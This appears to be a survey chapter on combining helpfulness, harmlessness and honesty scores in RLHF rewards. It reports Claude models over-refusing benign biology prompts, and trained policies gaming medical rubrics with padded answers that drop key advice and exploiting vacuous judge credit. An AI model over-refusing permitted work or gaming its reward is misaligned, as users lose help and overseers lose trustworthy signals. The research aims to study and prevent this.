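The results for biology are very different. *RefusalBench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of benign research prompts and Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7%. Three models from other companies refused at most 0.6% of all prompts, including the dangerous ones. The Claude figures come from only 12 benign prompts, each tried five times, so they are weak evidence about biology as a whole. Refusal also depended on framing. Amazon Nova Pro's overall refusal rate rose from 0.6% to 86.7% in one alternative version of the prompts.

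A reward that puts too much weight on harmlessness may explain some of these rates. Anthropic's results on coding requests related to cybersecurity fit that pattern: Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses more legitimate ones. But some refusals don't come from the policy. On OR-Bench-Hard, another set of difficult safe prompts, Jordan found that a separate classifier blocked 17.4% of requests to Opus 5, while the model itself refused 6.2%.

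Over-refusal rates also can't reveal the hedging policy. Jordan counted a reply as a refusal only if two model judges both labelled it one, and their rubric had a separate label for partial answers. A policy that answered every question with a few vague remarks could therefore have an over-refusal rate of zero. These rates are evidence about policies that refuse too often, which are lopsided rather than mediocre on every component.

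### Higher rubric scores and worse medical answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) tests whether the weighted sum itself can make answers worse. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts with GRPO. Like Mahmoud and colleagues, they used the weighted share of rubric criteria met as the reward.

They evaluated the trained policy on HealthBench, a benchmark of health questions, in two ways. Coverage is the score on a detailed rubric written for each question, the same type of rubric used in training. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians wrote and that were not used in training. These measure whether the response gets the main decision right for the user, such as by clearly telling someone to seek emergency care.

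Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. Responses became almost four times as long. The trained policy replied to the message "My baby has a fever" with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral in too much text.

Before any training, the researchers had edited the original model's answers to 300 medical questions and measured how each edit changed the reward. Mentioning a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Adding a needless high-risk test did not lower it. A policy could therefore omit the most important advice and more than make up for the lost reward by mentioning one extra item.

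They then changed one feature of training at a time. These are the results for the 4-billion-parameter model, usually averaged over three runs:

| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria worth more | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
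| Weighted sum, strong KL penalty | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| Weighted sum, one added criterion | 34.2 | 33.7 | 10,600 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric, one added criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 | 9,200 |

Shorter answers hardly helped. They were still more than twice as long as the original model's, so this test doesn't entirely rule out length as a cause, but ProRubric's answers were even longer and scored almost ten points higher. Tripling the weight of critical criteria didn't help either. A strong KL penalty restored most of the lost appropriateness, mainly by keeping the policy close to where it started.

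The researchers also fine-tuned the original model, without reinforcement learning, on example responses from the dataset that supplied the rubrics, and its appropriateness rose to 66.3. Those examples were the best of six attempts by rubric score, so good answers can score high on the rubrics, even though the policy trained on the weighted sum got its high scores with worse answers.

### Grouping criteria so that they must hold together

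The study's remedy, ProRubric, stops many of these exchanges. Before training, a language model sorts the criteria for each prompt into two to five groups that correspond to stages of a medical consultation. A group earns its weight only if every criterion in it holds. If q_i is 1 when the response satisfies criterion i and 0 otherwise, the group's score is

s_k = the product of q_i over all criteria i in group k

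and the reward is the weighted average of the group scores, where each group's weight is the sum of its criteria's weights.

For a question about neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, the original rubric had 32 criteria worth 233 points in total. ProRubric turned them into four groups: recognising an emergency (59 points), possible causes (118), expected tests (36) and clear communication (20). Each group has a failure clause that cancels its points under a stated condition. The emergency group, for example, loses its points if the answer presents the situation as non-urgent.

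Grouping criteria changes how much expected reward a policy gains by satisfying one more of them. In a group of three independent criteria, satisfying one adds the group's full weight multiplied by the probability that the other two hold. If each of the others has a 90% chance of holding, the gain is 81% of the group's weight, but if each has a 20% chance, it's only 4%. A policy therefore gains little from one correct detail in a section it otherwise gets wrong.

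ProRubric raised appropriateness by 10.8 points over the weighted sum without losing coverage. Grouping the original criteria without rewording them accounted for 8.9 of those points, so the aggregation rule matters. Having the judge read the whole checklist and then give a single overall score worked about as well as strict grouping.

Even ProRubric's 36.8 is far below the untrained model's 54.1. The reward still sums the groups, so a policy can neglect one group and earn points in another. Longer answers also still earned more reward, and ProRubric's were more than three times the original length.

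Mahmoud and colleagues had attributed a similar reversal to qualities that rubrics leave out. The table partly supports this explanation too. When the researchers added one criterion for whether the response answered the question, stayed in scope and suited the user, the ordinary sum recovered 8.2 points, almost as much as grouping did. Some of this gain is expected because the added criterion overlaps with the physicians' criteria. Using both remedies recovered 17.1 of the 28.1 lost points, which suggests that the missing qualities and the sum both contributed to the loss.

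The effect also depended on the subject. On a separate set of four general criteria, training on the sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. The researchers don't know why writing improved.

### How much depends on the judge

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large language model, rated the trained policies' answers using the physicians' criteria; no clinicians rated them. The researchers compared the model's judgements with physicians' labels on a separate set of responses, using a score that balances the two kinds of error. The model's judgements agreed with the physicians' labels slightly less well than the physicians agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65). The gap was wider on criteria about complex responses (0.45 against 0.57).

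A second judge, from the same model family as the judge used in training, recorded a fall in appropriateness of 8.2 points, from 78.0 to 69.8, compared with 28.1 points according to DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Appropriateness does seem to have fallen, but it is uncertain by how much. When judges compared pairs of answers without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 65.7% of the pairs with a clear winner, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 93.6%. But between ProRubric and the untrained model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro usually preferred ProRubric, while GPT-5.6-luna usually preferred the untrained model.

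This is strong evidence of compensation but not of uniform mediocrity. The policy misses the decision that matters most and gains points elsewhere, so its scores on individual criteria are uneven. Its tendency to mention things without analysing them comes closer to mediocrity, since an answer can mention many subjects and treat none of them well. Yes-or-no criteria encourage this because a brief mention that passes scores as much as a careful explanation.

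### Credit for empty assurances

A judge can also give full credit for a remark that barely helps. Fan and Yoon call this vacuous credit in *MetaRubric* (October 2026), a study of medical rubrics. In one example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after getting a stent and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the assistant to ask where the patient lives. The assistant only says that guidelines differ between regions and never suggests a schedule, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

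To test how common this was, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 responses that had received credit during training. GPT-5.5 deleted everything that satisfied a particular criterion and left the general statements in place. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of the cases where it had given it before, and GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 removed the general statements instead and kept the required content, the two judges gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases. The required content made some difference, but usually not enough to change the verdict. (If GPT-5.5 sometimes left part of the required content in place, the true problem is smaller.)

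A single undeserved point can reverse the direction of an update. Suppose four responses receive rewards of 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and 0.2 of the first response's reward is vacuous credit. GRPO gives that response a positive advantage because its reward is above the average of 0.525. Without the vacuous credit, its reward would be 0.4, below the new average of 0.475, and training would make the response less likely.

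Fan and Yoon trained Qwen3-8B with each of the two judges. In both cases, the training reward rose while the score from a panel of three stronger judges fell. The panel credited a criterion only if all three members agreed. This rule lowers the absolute scores but doesn't by itself explain the decline.

Their remedy is to have the judge give three scores on each criterion: whether the response satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether evidence supports it. The credit for the criterion is the lowest of the three. A minimum makes sense here because all three conditions have to hold for the same point. A minimum over helpfulness and harmlessness would wrongly penalize a correct refusal for not helping someone with a harmful aim. The full method also revises the rubrics during training and separately tests whether another model can find the relevant facts in the response.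 It improved accuracy on PubMedQA, a medical question-answering benchmark, by 6.0 to 20.4 points over ordinary GRPO, depending on the base model. Because this result is for the full method, we can't tell from it how much the minimum contributed.

Of all these cases, vacuous credit comes closest to the hedging policy, because cautious general statements can earn points on many criteria without giving the user what she asked for. But the deletion test concerns the judges' mistakes, while the hedging policy in the constructed example earns 0.7 from accurate scores, so a better judge would not remove its advantage. The trained policy's real performance on the affected criteria was also poor rather than mediocre, because the required content was missing altogether. Finally, vacuous credit persisted throughout training, which is weaker evidence than a steady rise towards bland answers would have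 been.

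## Rules that stop one component from paying for another

A weighted sum sets an exchange rate between components, so a policy can make up for a low score on one by scoring high on others. Other aggregation rules limit or forbid this compensation, but they have three problems. A policy that rarely satisfies the hard component may get nothing to learn from, someone has to decide how much of a component is enough, and the policy may game the score of the component that the rule protects.

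### From the average to the minimum

The mildest alternatives belong to one family, the generalized mean. For two scores a and b between 0 and 1, it is

M_p(a, b) = ((a^p + b^p) / 2)^(1/p)

With p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, the lower score counts for more. The result approaches the geometric mean, √(ab), as p approaches 0, and the lower of the two scores as p approaches minus infinity. The table applies the formula to two invented responses. The lopsided one has scores of 0.9 and 0.3, and the balanced one has 0.55 on both.

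| p | Lopsided | Balanced | Value of a small gain on the lopsided response's lower score, relative to its higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 1/3 |
| 1 (average) | 0.60 | 0.55 | 1 |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 0.52 | 0.55 | 3 |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 0.45 | 0.55 | 9 |
| −∞ (minimum) | 0.30 | 0.55 | Unlimited |

The last column equals (0.9/0.3)^(1−p). When p is below 1, a generalized mean therefore acts like a weighted sum whose weights shift towards whichever component currently scores lower.

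The designer chooses p instead of weights, but the components' scales still matter. If one judge consistently gives lower scores than the other, the minimum is nearly always that judge's score, and the other component rarely affects the reward.

*MINT* (Tu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses the minimum to choose training pairs for DPO, in training policies for emotional support dialogues and for haggling over a price. For each turn, the starting policy writes eight replies, with prompts that steer some towards the task and others towards rapport. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters then scores each reply from 0 to 1 on achievement and on emotional quality, and the lower score is the reply's minimum. The reply with the highest minimum is the preferred one and the reply with the lowest is the rejected one. The pair is discarded if their minimums differ by less than 0.25, so a turn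 on which every reply fails the hard component produces no training pair.

The rule can reject a balanced reply, although Tu and colleagues call the rejected reply the most lopsided. For example, it would reject a reply that scores (0.1, 0.1) before one that scores (0.9, 0.2). The policy therefore learns partly to avoid bad replies, which it would also learn from a summed reward.

They tested the emotional-support policy on 406 turns from conversations that it hadn't trained on. Compared with the fine-tuned policy that DPO started from, achievement rose from 0.53 to 0.72 and emotional quality from 0.47 to 0.71. The average of the lower of the two scores rose from 0.37 to 0.64, and in price negotiation it rose from 0.58 to 0.66.

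These results don't establish that the minimum works better than the sum, because the experiments didn't include a policy trained on pairs chosen by the sum. The same judge chose the pairs and graded the results, and its instructions could be gamed. Acknowledging the user's feelings makes up 40% of the score for emotional quality, and even a brief mention of them gets a moderate to high mark. A stock phrase could therefore raise the component that the minimum is supposed to protect.

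The advantage also shrank in longer conversations. Over ten turns with a simulated user, the lower score averaged 0.29 for MINT, 0.15 for the fine-tuned policy and 0.32 for the model before any fine-tuning, so MINT mostly repaired damage from fine-tuning. In negotiation, its lead fell from 0.077 on the opening turn to 0.001 over eight turns. Tu and colleagues conclude that choosing pairs by the minimum helps in proportion to how unbalanced the starting policy is.

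### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

OpenAI had trained earlier models, including its reasoning model o3, to either answer a request in full or refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to want. As a result, their responses depended too much on how a request was worded. For example, o3 gave full instructions when a user asked in neutral technical terms how to ignite a firework compound from a distance, but refused when the user asked for the same information in blunter words.

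Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the method that OpenAI used for GPT-5 instead. One reward model scores the safety of the response, s, and another scores its helpfulness, h, both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

R = h · s

A response that fully complies with OpenAI's content policy gets a safety score, s, of 1, a severe violation gets 0, and minor or borderline violations score in between. Each point of helpfulness adds s points of reward, so extra detail does not increase the reward for a response that scores 0 for safety.

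A refusal can still earn a high reward because the helpfulness model gives a high score to a response that helps either directly or indirectly. Direct helpfulness means doing what the user asked. Indirect helpfulness means serving the user's underlying needs, for example by explaining the refusal clearly and offering safe alternatives. This addresses the problem in the hedging example, where the product was higher for vague remarks (0.49) than for a correct refusal (0.10). If a refusal to help someone break into a neighbour's router also explained how to secure one's own, its helpfulness might be 0.6 and its reward 0.60, which is higher than the reward for hedging. The improvement comes from a better definition of helpfulness, with no change to the aggregation rule.

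Multiplying the scores still lets helpfulness compensate for some loss of safety. A response with full helpfulness and a safety score of 0.7 gets a reward of 0.70, more than a perfectly safe response with a helpfulness of 0.6. OpenAI describes the aim as strict adherence to its safety policy, but greater helpfulness can offset a violation unless the safety score is 0. In effect, the people who write the content policy and decide how severe each violation is also determine how much helpfulness is needed to offset it.

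OpenAI compared safe-completion training with refusal training in a controlled experiment, using two models similar to o4-mini that were meant to differ only in their safety training. It also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, judged responses to 2,000 real prompts about illicit behaviour.

| Comparison and training | Share of responses rated safe | Share of comparisons won on helpfulness |
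|---|---|---|
| Controlled, refusal | 0.87 | 30% |
| Controlled, safe-completion | 0.90 | 53% |
| o3, refusal | 0.85 | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking, safe-completion | 0.90 | 56% |

Automatic graders used OpenAI's policy to judge responses to about 9,000 prompts. In the controlled experiment, safety improved on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses and stayed about the same on other requests. On malicious requests, the helpfulness of the safe responses rose by more than a point on a scale from 1 to 4. A bare refusal scores 1 on that scale and a refusal with useful alternatives scores up to 3, so the scale measures nearly what the training rewarded. The human comparisons are better evidence that the responses became more useful.

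Unsafe answers also became less harmful. Among unsafe responses to prompts about dangerous biology, graders rated 42.7% of o3's as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. A graded safety score should have this effect because, unlike a pass-or-fail score, it rewards a policy for making an unsafe answer less harmful.

This is good evidence for the whole method but little evidence for multiplication itself, because the comparison was with refusal training, not with a weighted sum of the same two scores. OpenAI had also changed the example answers that the model imitates before reinforcement learning, and relaxed its policy on wrongdoing so that general information was no longer a violation. Indirect helpfulness is probably the easiest part of the reward to game. Fan and Yoon found that judges readily give credit for empty remarks, so a model could learn to end every refusal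 with a standard list of offers.

### Llama 2's switch between two reward models

For its Llama 2 chat models, Meta also trained separate reward models for safety and helpfulness. The rule in *Llama 2* (2023) never combines their scores. It uses one or the other:

R = R_safety, if the prompt carries a safety tag or R_safety is below 0.15

R = R_helpfulness, otherwise

On an ordinary prompt, a response with a safety score below 0.15 gets no extra reward for being more helpful, but each small improvement in safety still raises its reward. This gives the policy more to learn from than a gate that gives no reward until the response passes. Above 0.15, extra safety doesn't raise the reward, so the policy has no incentive to widen its safety margin.

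Meta chose the 0.15 threshold using a safety test set. At that value, 89% of flagged responses were unsafe, but the rule flagged only 55% of the unsafe responses. Any of the other 45% that occur on prompts without a safety tag receive their full helpfulness score. A policy rewarded for helpfulness could therefore learn to produce more of these responses.

The switch can also give an unsafe response a higher reward than a safe one, because the two rewards can come from different models. Suppose one response to an ordinary prompt is unsafe, with a safety score of 0.14, and another is safe but useless, with a helpfulness score of 0.05. The unsafe response gets the higher reward. Meta converts the scores to log-odds and standardises them before training, but this doesn't change their order. To prevent this, the rule would need an upper limit on the reward for unsafe responses or a lower limit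 on the reward for safe ones.

### A floor and a multiplier

Instead of choosing how much one component is worth, a designer can state how much of it is enough and maximise another component subject to that requirement. With a floor b on safety, the problem is

maximise J_help(π) subject to J_safe(π) ≥ b

where J is again a policy's average score. The standard way to solve it introduces a Lagrange multiplier, λ, and maximises

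J_help(π) + λ · (J_safe(π) − b)

For any fixed λ this is an ordinary weighted sum, since b is a constant. Here, though, the designer sets the safety floor, and training adjusts λ to find the weight that goes with it. When the policy's average safety is below the floor, λ rises and safety counts for more. When the average is above the floor, λ falls, though never below zero.

A floor on average harmlessness stops helpfulness from making up for a low harmlessness score, but it still lets harmless answers make up for harmful ones. In the discussion of the Pareto front, policy A scores 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.1 for harmlessness, and policy C scores 0.1 and 1.0. A coin toss between them averages 0.55 on both. If the designer sets the floor at 0.55, the coin toss is the most helpful policy that meets it, although half of its answers are as dangerous as A's.

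The example also shows why multipliers can be unstable. A has the highest total when λ is below 1, and C does when λ is above 1. As λ moves back and forth around 1, the policy may swing between answering everything and refusing everything. The policy meets the floor on average over the run, but the final policy could be either extreme. A KL penalty softens the swings, because the best policy then changes smoothly with λ.

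The designer also has to decide which component to put a floor on, because once that floor is met, training favours the other component. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) maximises safety with a floor on helpfulness, the reverse of the usual arrangement. In an experiment with pairs of candidate responses, its policy raised the average safety score from −1.90 to −1.60 and helpfulness from −0.89 to −0.65, almost exactly the floor. All of these scores came from learned reward models, so they are evidence that the method enforces the constraint but not that the responses were better.

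### Safe RLHF

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) applied this kind of constraint to language models. Crowdworkers first checked each response against 14 categories of harm, then ranked responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference. This supports the premise that separate components are easier to judge than overall quality.

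A threshold needs a scale with a meaningful zero, which the Bradley-Terry model doesn't provide. Dai and colleagues therefore trained their cost model on both the rankings and the safety labels. They assigned a cost of zero to a hypothetical response exactly on the border between safe and unsafe, and trained the model to score harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below it.

They wanted every response to have a cost of at most zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they settled for a limit on the average:

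average cost ≤ −d

They set d by hand, at 0 for the first round of training and 3 for the next two. Because the limit applies to the average cost, low-cost responses can offset a harmful one. If nine responses have a cost of −5 and one has a cost of 10, the average is −3.5, which meets the stricter limit (d = 3) even though one response in ten is very harmful.

After each step, they updated the multiplier according to

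ln λ_new = ln λ + α · λ · (average cost + d)

With α = 0.04, as in the later rounds, and λ = 1, an average cost 2 points above the limit raises λ to 1.08, and one 2 points below lowers it to 0.92. If λ has fallen to 0.1, the same excess raises it by less than 1%. A long period of safe behaviour would therefore make the multiplier slow to react to new violations. If the policy can't bring its average cost down to the limit, λ keeps growing until safety makes up almost all of the objective.

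The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model for three rounds. They collected new human judgements in each round and added prompts designed to provoke harmful answers from the second round on. According to the crowdworkers, the share of harmful responses on the test prompts fell from 53.1% to 2.5%. Human ratings of helpfulness also rose substantially.

Dai and colleagues also trained policies on seven fixed weights, with the reward R − ν · C, where R is the reward model's score, C is the cost and ν ranged from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one component but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but GPT-4 still judged them worse than Safe RLHF on helpfulness and harmlessness combined. Safe RLHF's advantage may come from changing the weight as the policy improves, since at any moment it is also training on a weighted sum. The comparison is imperfect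 because Safe RLHF divides its update by 1 + λ and the fixed-weight formula has no such division, so a large ν would also weaken the KL penalty relative to the reward.

Later researchers have mostly tried to make the method more stable or the limit more reliable. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) describes Safe RLHF as more complex and less stable than standard RLHF because it adjusts the policy and the multiplier at the same time. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that the trained policy is not guaranteed to meet the limit, and replaces the constraint on the average with one designed to hold with high confidence.

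*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty. If such a penalty counts only the amount by which each response exceeds the limit, max(0, C), safe responses can no longer offset harmful ones. In the ten-response example, the nine safe responses contribute nothing, and the harmful one contributes the full amount of its excess. The designer still has to choose the size of the penalty, which is again a weight.

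*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes other successors that constrain the whole distribution of costs or solve the problem by supervised learning. Its own method leaves the model's parameters unchanged and applies the trade-off while the model generates a response.

Even a firmer limit constrains only the cost model's score, so a policy that exploits the model's errors can satisfy any of these constraints without being safe. In Safe RLHF, the cost model correctly classified 95.6% of responses as safe or unsafe in the first round, but only about 85% in the next two, after the researchers added the provocative prompts.

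### A ceiling where the reward model stops working

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) assume that a policy will game every component if training pushes hard enough. They use constraints to stop each score from rising past its "proxy point", beyond which it is no longer a good guide to quality.

Their policy, the small language model GPT-2, learned to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One reward component, METEOR, measured how closely the line matched the words of a reference reply, counting synonyms as matches. The other measured whether the two had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. The evaluation score was an average of several other automatic measures of the text's quality and variety, used as a cheap substitute for human ratings.

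To find the proxy points, they did the following.

1. Train policies on one component at a time, with no KL penalty.
2. Plot the evaluation score against the component's score as training proceeds. It rises and then falls, and the peak is that component's proxy point.
3. Fit a smooth surface that predicts the evaluation score from both component scores together, and find its highest point.

The last step matters because the components are correlated, so raising one tends to change the other. The highest point on the surface differed from the pair of separate peaks, and using it to set the thresholds gave better results.

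They then tried several kinds of constraint. The most successful one keeps the policy as close as possible to the original model while holding each component exactly at its threshold θ_i:

minimise KL(π, π_ref) subject to J_i(π) = θ_i for every i

Each multiplier can range from −1 to 1. A component's weight is positive while its score is below the threshold. If the score overshoots, the weight becomes negative and training pushes the score back down. A version that required each score to be at least θ_i did almost as well. Maximising a weighted sum with a ceiling on each score did worse, probably because training was less stable.

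Both of the better versions scored higher in evaluation than PPO with fixed weights, even though Moskovitz and colleagues had picked the best fixed weights from ten trial runs. The constrained policy also held up better when they trained for three times as long. But the thresholds had to be accurate. Lowering them by 10% made the policy improve faster at first but level off sooner, and raising them by 10% let it exploit the scores past the point where they were useful.

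A ceiling of this kind might have helped Anthropic's early assistants, whose training had pushed harmlessness too far. But to set the ceiling, the designer needs a measure of true quality, at least occasionally during training, and the policy could in principle exploit that measure too. Finding the proxy points also takes several runs. Moskovitz and colleagues showed that a search algorithm could adjust the thresholds during a single, longer run, but they caution that the range of workable thresholds was small in their task, so the search may have started close to a good answer. The experiments used one small model, two components and no human ratings.

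Two later papers address weaknesses in the multipliers. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applied the method to a reward model based on a language model. The smooth function that kept the multipliers between −1 and 1 made them slow to change, so they stayed high for too long after the policy had met its target. Cutting them off at −1 and 1 instead worked faster. Moskovitz and colleagues had acknowledged that the theory guarantees convergence only for the average of the policies over a run, not for the final one. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) presents a method whose final policy provably converges.

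### Strict priority

The strictest rule, a lexicographic ordering, allows no exchange at all, because the second component only breaks ties on the first:

maximise J_2(π) among the policies that maximise J_1(π)

Lexicographic reinforcement learning trains policies to follow such an ordering. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) gives a reason for wanting one. It considers an agent that uses a fixed weighting to choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. As the task becomes more valuable, the probability that the agent breaks the rule approaches one, even where people never approve of breaking it. Suppose obeying the rule is worth 10 points and a logistic function turns the difference in points into a probability. The agent then breaks the rule 0.7% of the time when the task is worth 5 points, 50% when it is worth 10, and 99.3% when it is worth 15.

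The argument has less force when scores have an upper limit. If safety is either 0 or 1 and helpfulness can't exceed 1, any weight above 1 on safety gives it strict priority for each response. (Strict priority between average scores is still out of reach for a scalar reward, as Skalse and Abate proved.)

Strict priority can give up a large gain in a lower-priority component for a tiny gain in a higher-priority one. Suppose safety comes first, and two policies have average safety scores of 0.931 and 0.930 and helpfulness scores of 0.1 and 0.9. The first policy ranks higher although it is almost useless, even if the difference in safety is only measurement error. Adding a tolerance τ prevents this. The designer finds the best achievable score on the first component, J_1*, and then maximises the second subject to J_1 ≥ J_1* − τ. This is again a constraint, but its floor depends on the best achievable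 score, and the designer has to choose τ.

Strict priority also makes errors in the first component as damaging as possible. Under a weighted sum, a policy exploits a flaw in the safety score only while the gain outweighs the loss of helpfulness, but under strict priority it accepts any loss of helpfulness for any gain in the safety score. If the safety model slightly prefers an empty refusal to a careful answer, as Anthropic's crowdworkers once did, the highest-scoring policy refuses everything. Brennan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about absolute prohibitions, based on a theoretical model and experiments with small neural networks. They conclude that later training can't weaken a prohibition, which is valuable when a single violation would be disastrous, but that experience can't correct a mistaken prohibition either.

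### When almost every response fails

The rules also differ in what a policy learns while it is failing. The earlier example of eight responses to a hard mathematics problem illustrates the difference. In one group, no response is correct and two are brief. In the other, one response is correct but long, and two are wrong but brief. Correctness and brevity each score 0 or 1, correctness is the component to protect, and GRPO standardises the total.

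| Rule | None correct: brief guess | One correct: correct answer | One correct: brief guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sum | 1.73 | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| Minimum, product or Llama 2's switch | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constraint, with λ = 10 on correctness | 1.73 | 2.62 | −0.15 |
| Strict priority, as a very large weight | 1.73 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| Gate | 0 | 2.65 | −0.38 |

The minimum, the product and the switch don't reward guessing, but they also don't reward the one correct answer, because it isn't brief. In Li and colleagues' two-strategy model, the product gives the shortcut and the serious attempt the same average reward, since each earns both components equally often. Any generalized mean with p above 0 gives the same advantages as the equal sum here, because a response that earns one of the two components still scores above zero.

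A constraint and a strict priority both favour the correct answer when there is one. But when all eight responses are wrong, the constraint's multiplier cancels, just as the small weight on brevity did earlier, and the whole update rewards guessing. Strict priority also fails, because the responses tie on correctness and are then ranked by brevity.

Only Li and colleagues' trust-anchored gate ignores the guesses in both groups and still rewards the correct answer.

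Details of the training method can change these results. Safe RLHF uses PPO and calculates separate advantages for reward and cost before applying the multiplier. If GRPO did the same with correctness and brevity, dividing by 1 + λ as Safe RLHF does, a brief guess in the group with no correct response would get an advantage of only 0.16 at λ = 10. Partial credit would also help the minimum and the product. If a wrong answer with sound reasoning scored 0.3 for correctness and a blind guess scored 0, the policy could start learning before it solved its first problem, provided that some of the well-reasoned attempts also earned credit for brevity.

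## Honesty as a reward component

Every aggregation rule takes the component scores as given, and honesty is harder to score than helpfulness or harmlessness. A judge can usually tell from an answer whether it would be useful or dangerous, but its honesty also depends on what the model had reason to believe, which the judge can't see.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong. Anyone who saw the three answers together would know that the model was guessing, but a judge who scores one response at a time sees only a plausible date in the right format.

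### Truthfulness, calibration and non-deception

Definitions of honesty often combine several qualities. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026), for example, defines it as being "truthful, calibrated, and transparent about uncertainty". A response can have one of these qualities without the others. If a model guesses someone's birthday at random, states it as fact and happens to be right, its answer is true, but its confidence was unjustified and it misled the user by not saying the answer was a guess.

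Truthfulness, meaning that the claims are true, is easy to reward when a program can compare the answer with a known one, although a lucky guess then earns as much reward as knowledge. For most other questions the reward comes from ratings, and a rater who can't check a claim can only judge whether it sounds true. Raters do catch some falsehoods, and Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that RLHF reduces common misconceptions, so *The Polite Liar* (2025) overstates the problem when it argues that none of the signals in RLHF encode truth. But helpfulness ratings seem to be a poor guide to accuracy. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026), a reward model trained only on harmlessness judged factuality better than one trained only on helpfulness.

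To reward calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, a designer needs a measure of confidence. *CalibraRL* (2026) uses the average probability that the policy gave to each token of its answer. This takes little computation but can be misleading. Suppose an answer has nine tokens, and the policy gave a probability of 0.99 to eight of them and 0.2 to the one that names the month, the only part that matters. The average is 0.90, although the policy's confidence in the month was low.

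Non-deception means not trying to create a false impression. A true statement can still be deceptive, as when a financial adviser mentions a fund's strong past returns but leaves out its high risks. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls this paltering, and a program that checks facts would give it a full score. People are not reliable judges of it either. When Liang and colleagues asked participants to label paltering, vague qualifiers and similar faults, the participants agreed only slightly more than chance would predict (Krippendorff's α was between 0.03 and 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement).

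### What a wrong answer should cost

Unlike with the other components, a designer can derive the weight that calibration needs. Kalai and colleagues start with the scoring most benchmarks use, which gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A guess has some chance of earning a point and "I don't know" has none, so guessing always gives a higher expected score. Of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

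They propose a penalty for wrong answers. A correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t), where t is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. If the model's answer has a probability p of being correct, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive exactly when p is greater than t, so answering pays only above the threshold.

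| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score if p = 0.6 | If p = 0.8 | If p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

(The 2025 paper gives the penalty at t = 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

It is much easier to say how sure a model should be before it answers a question about drug doses than to say how many points of helpfulness a point of honesty is worth, which few people could do. If the model should be 99% sure, and a right answer earns 1 point and declining to answer earns 0, the penalty for a wrong answer has to be 99 points. The crash penalty for self-driving cars came from the same kind of reasoning.

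A reward for abstaining can replace the penalty. The successor paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives 1 for a correct answer, t for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. These scores differ from the first set only by a shift and a change of scale. GRPO removes both when it standardises a group, so the two versions would train a policy in the same way.

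A designer can even avoid choosing t. Suppose the model states a confidence c along with its answer, and the reward is its average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1, treating it as answering whenever c is above the threshold. With y = 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

y · c + (1 − c²)/2

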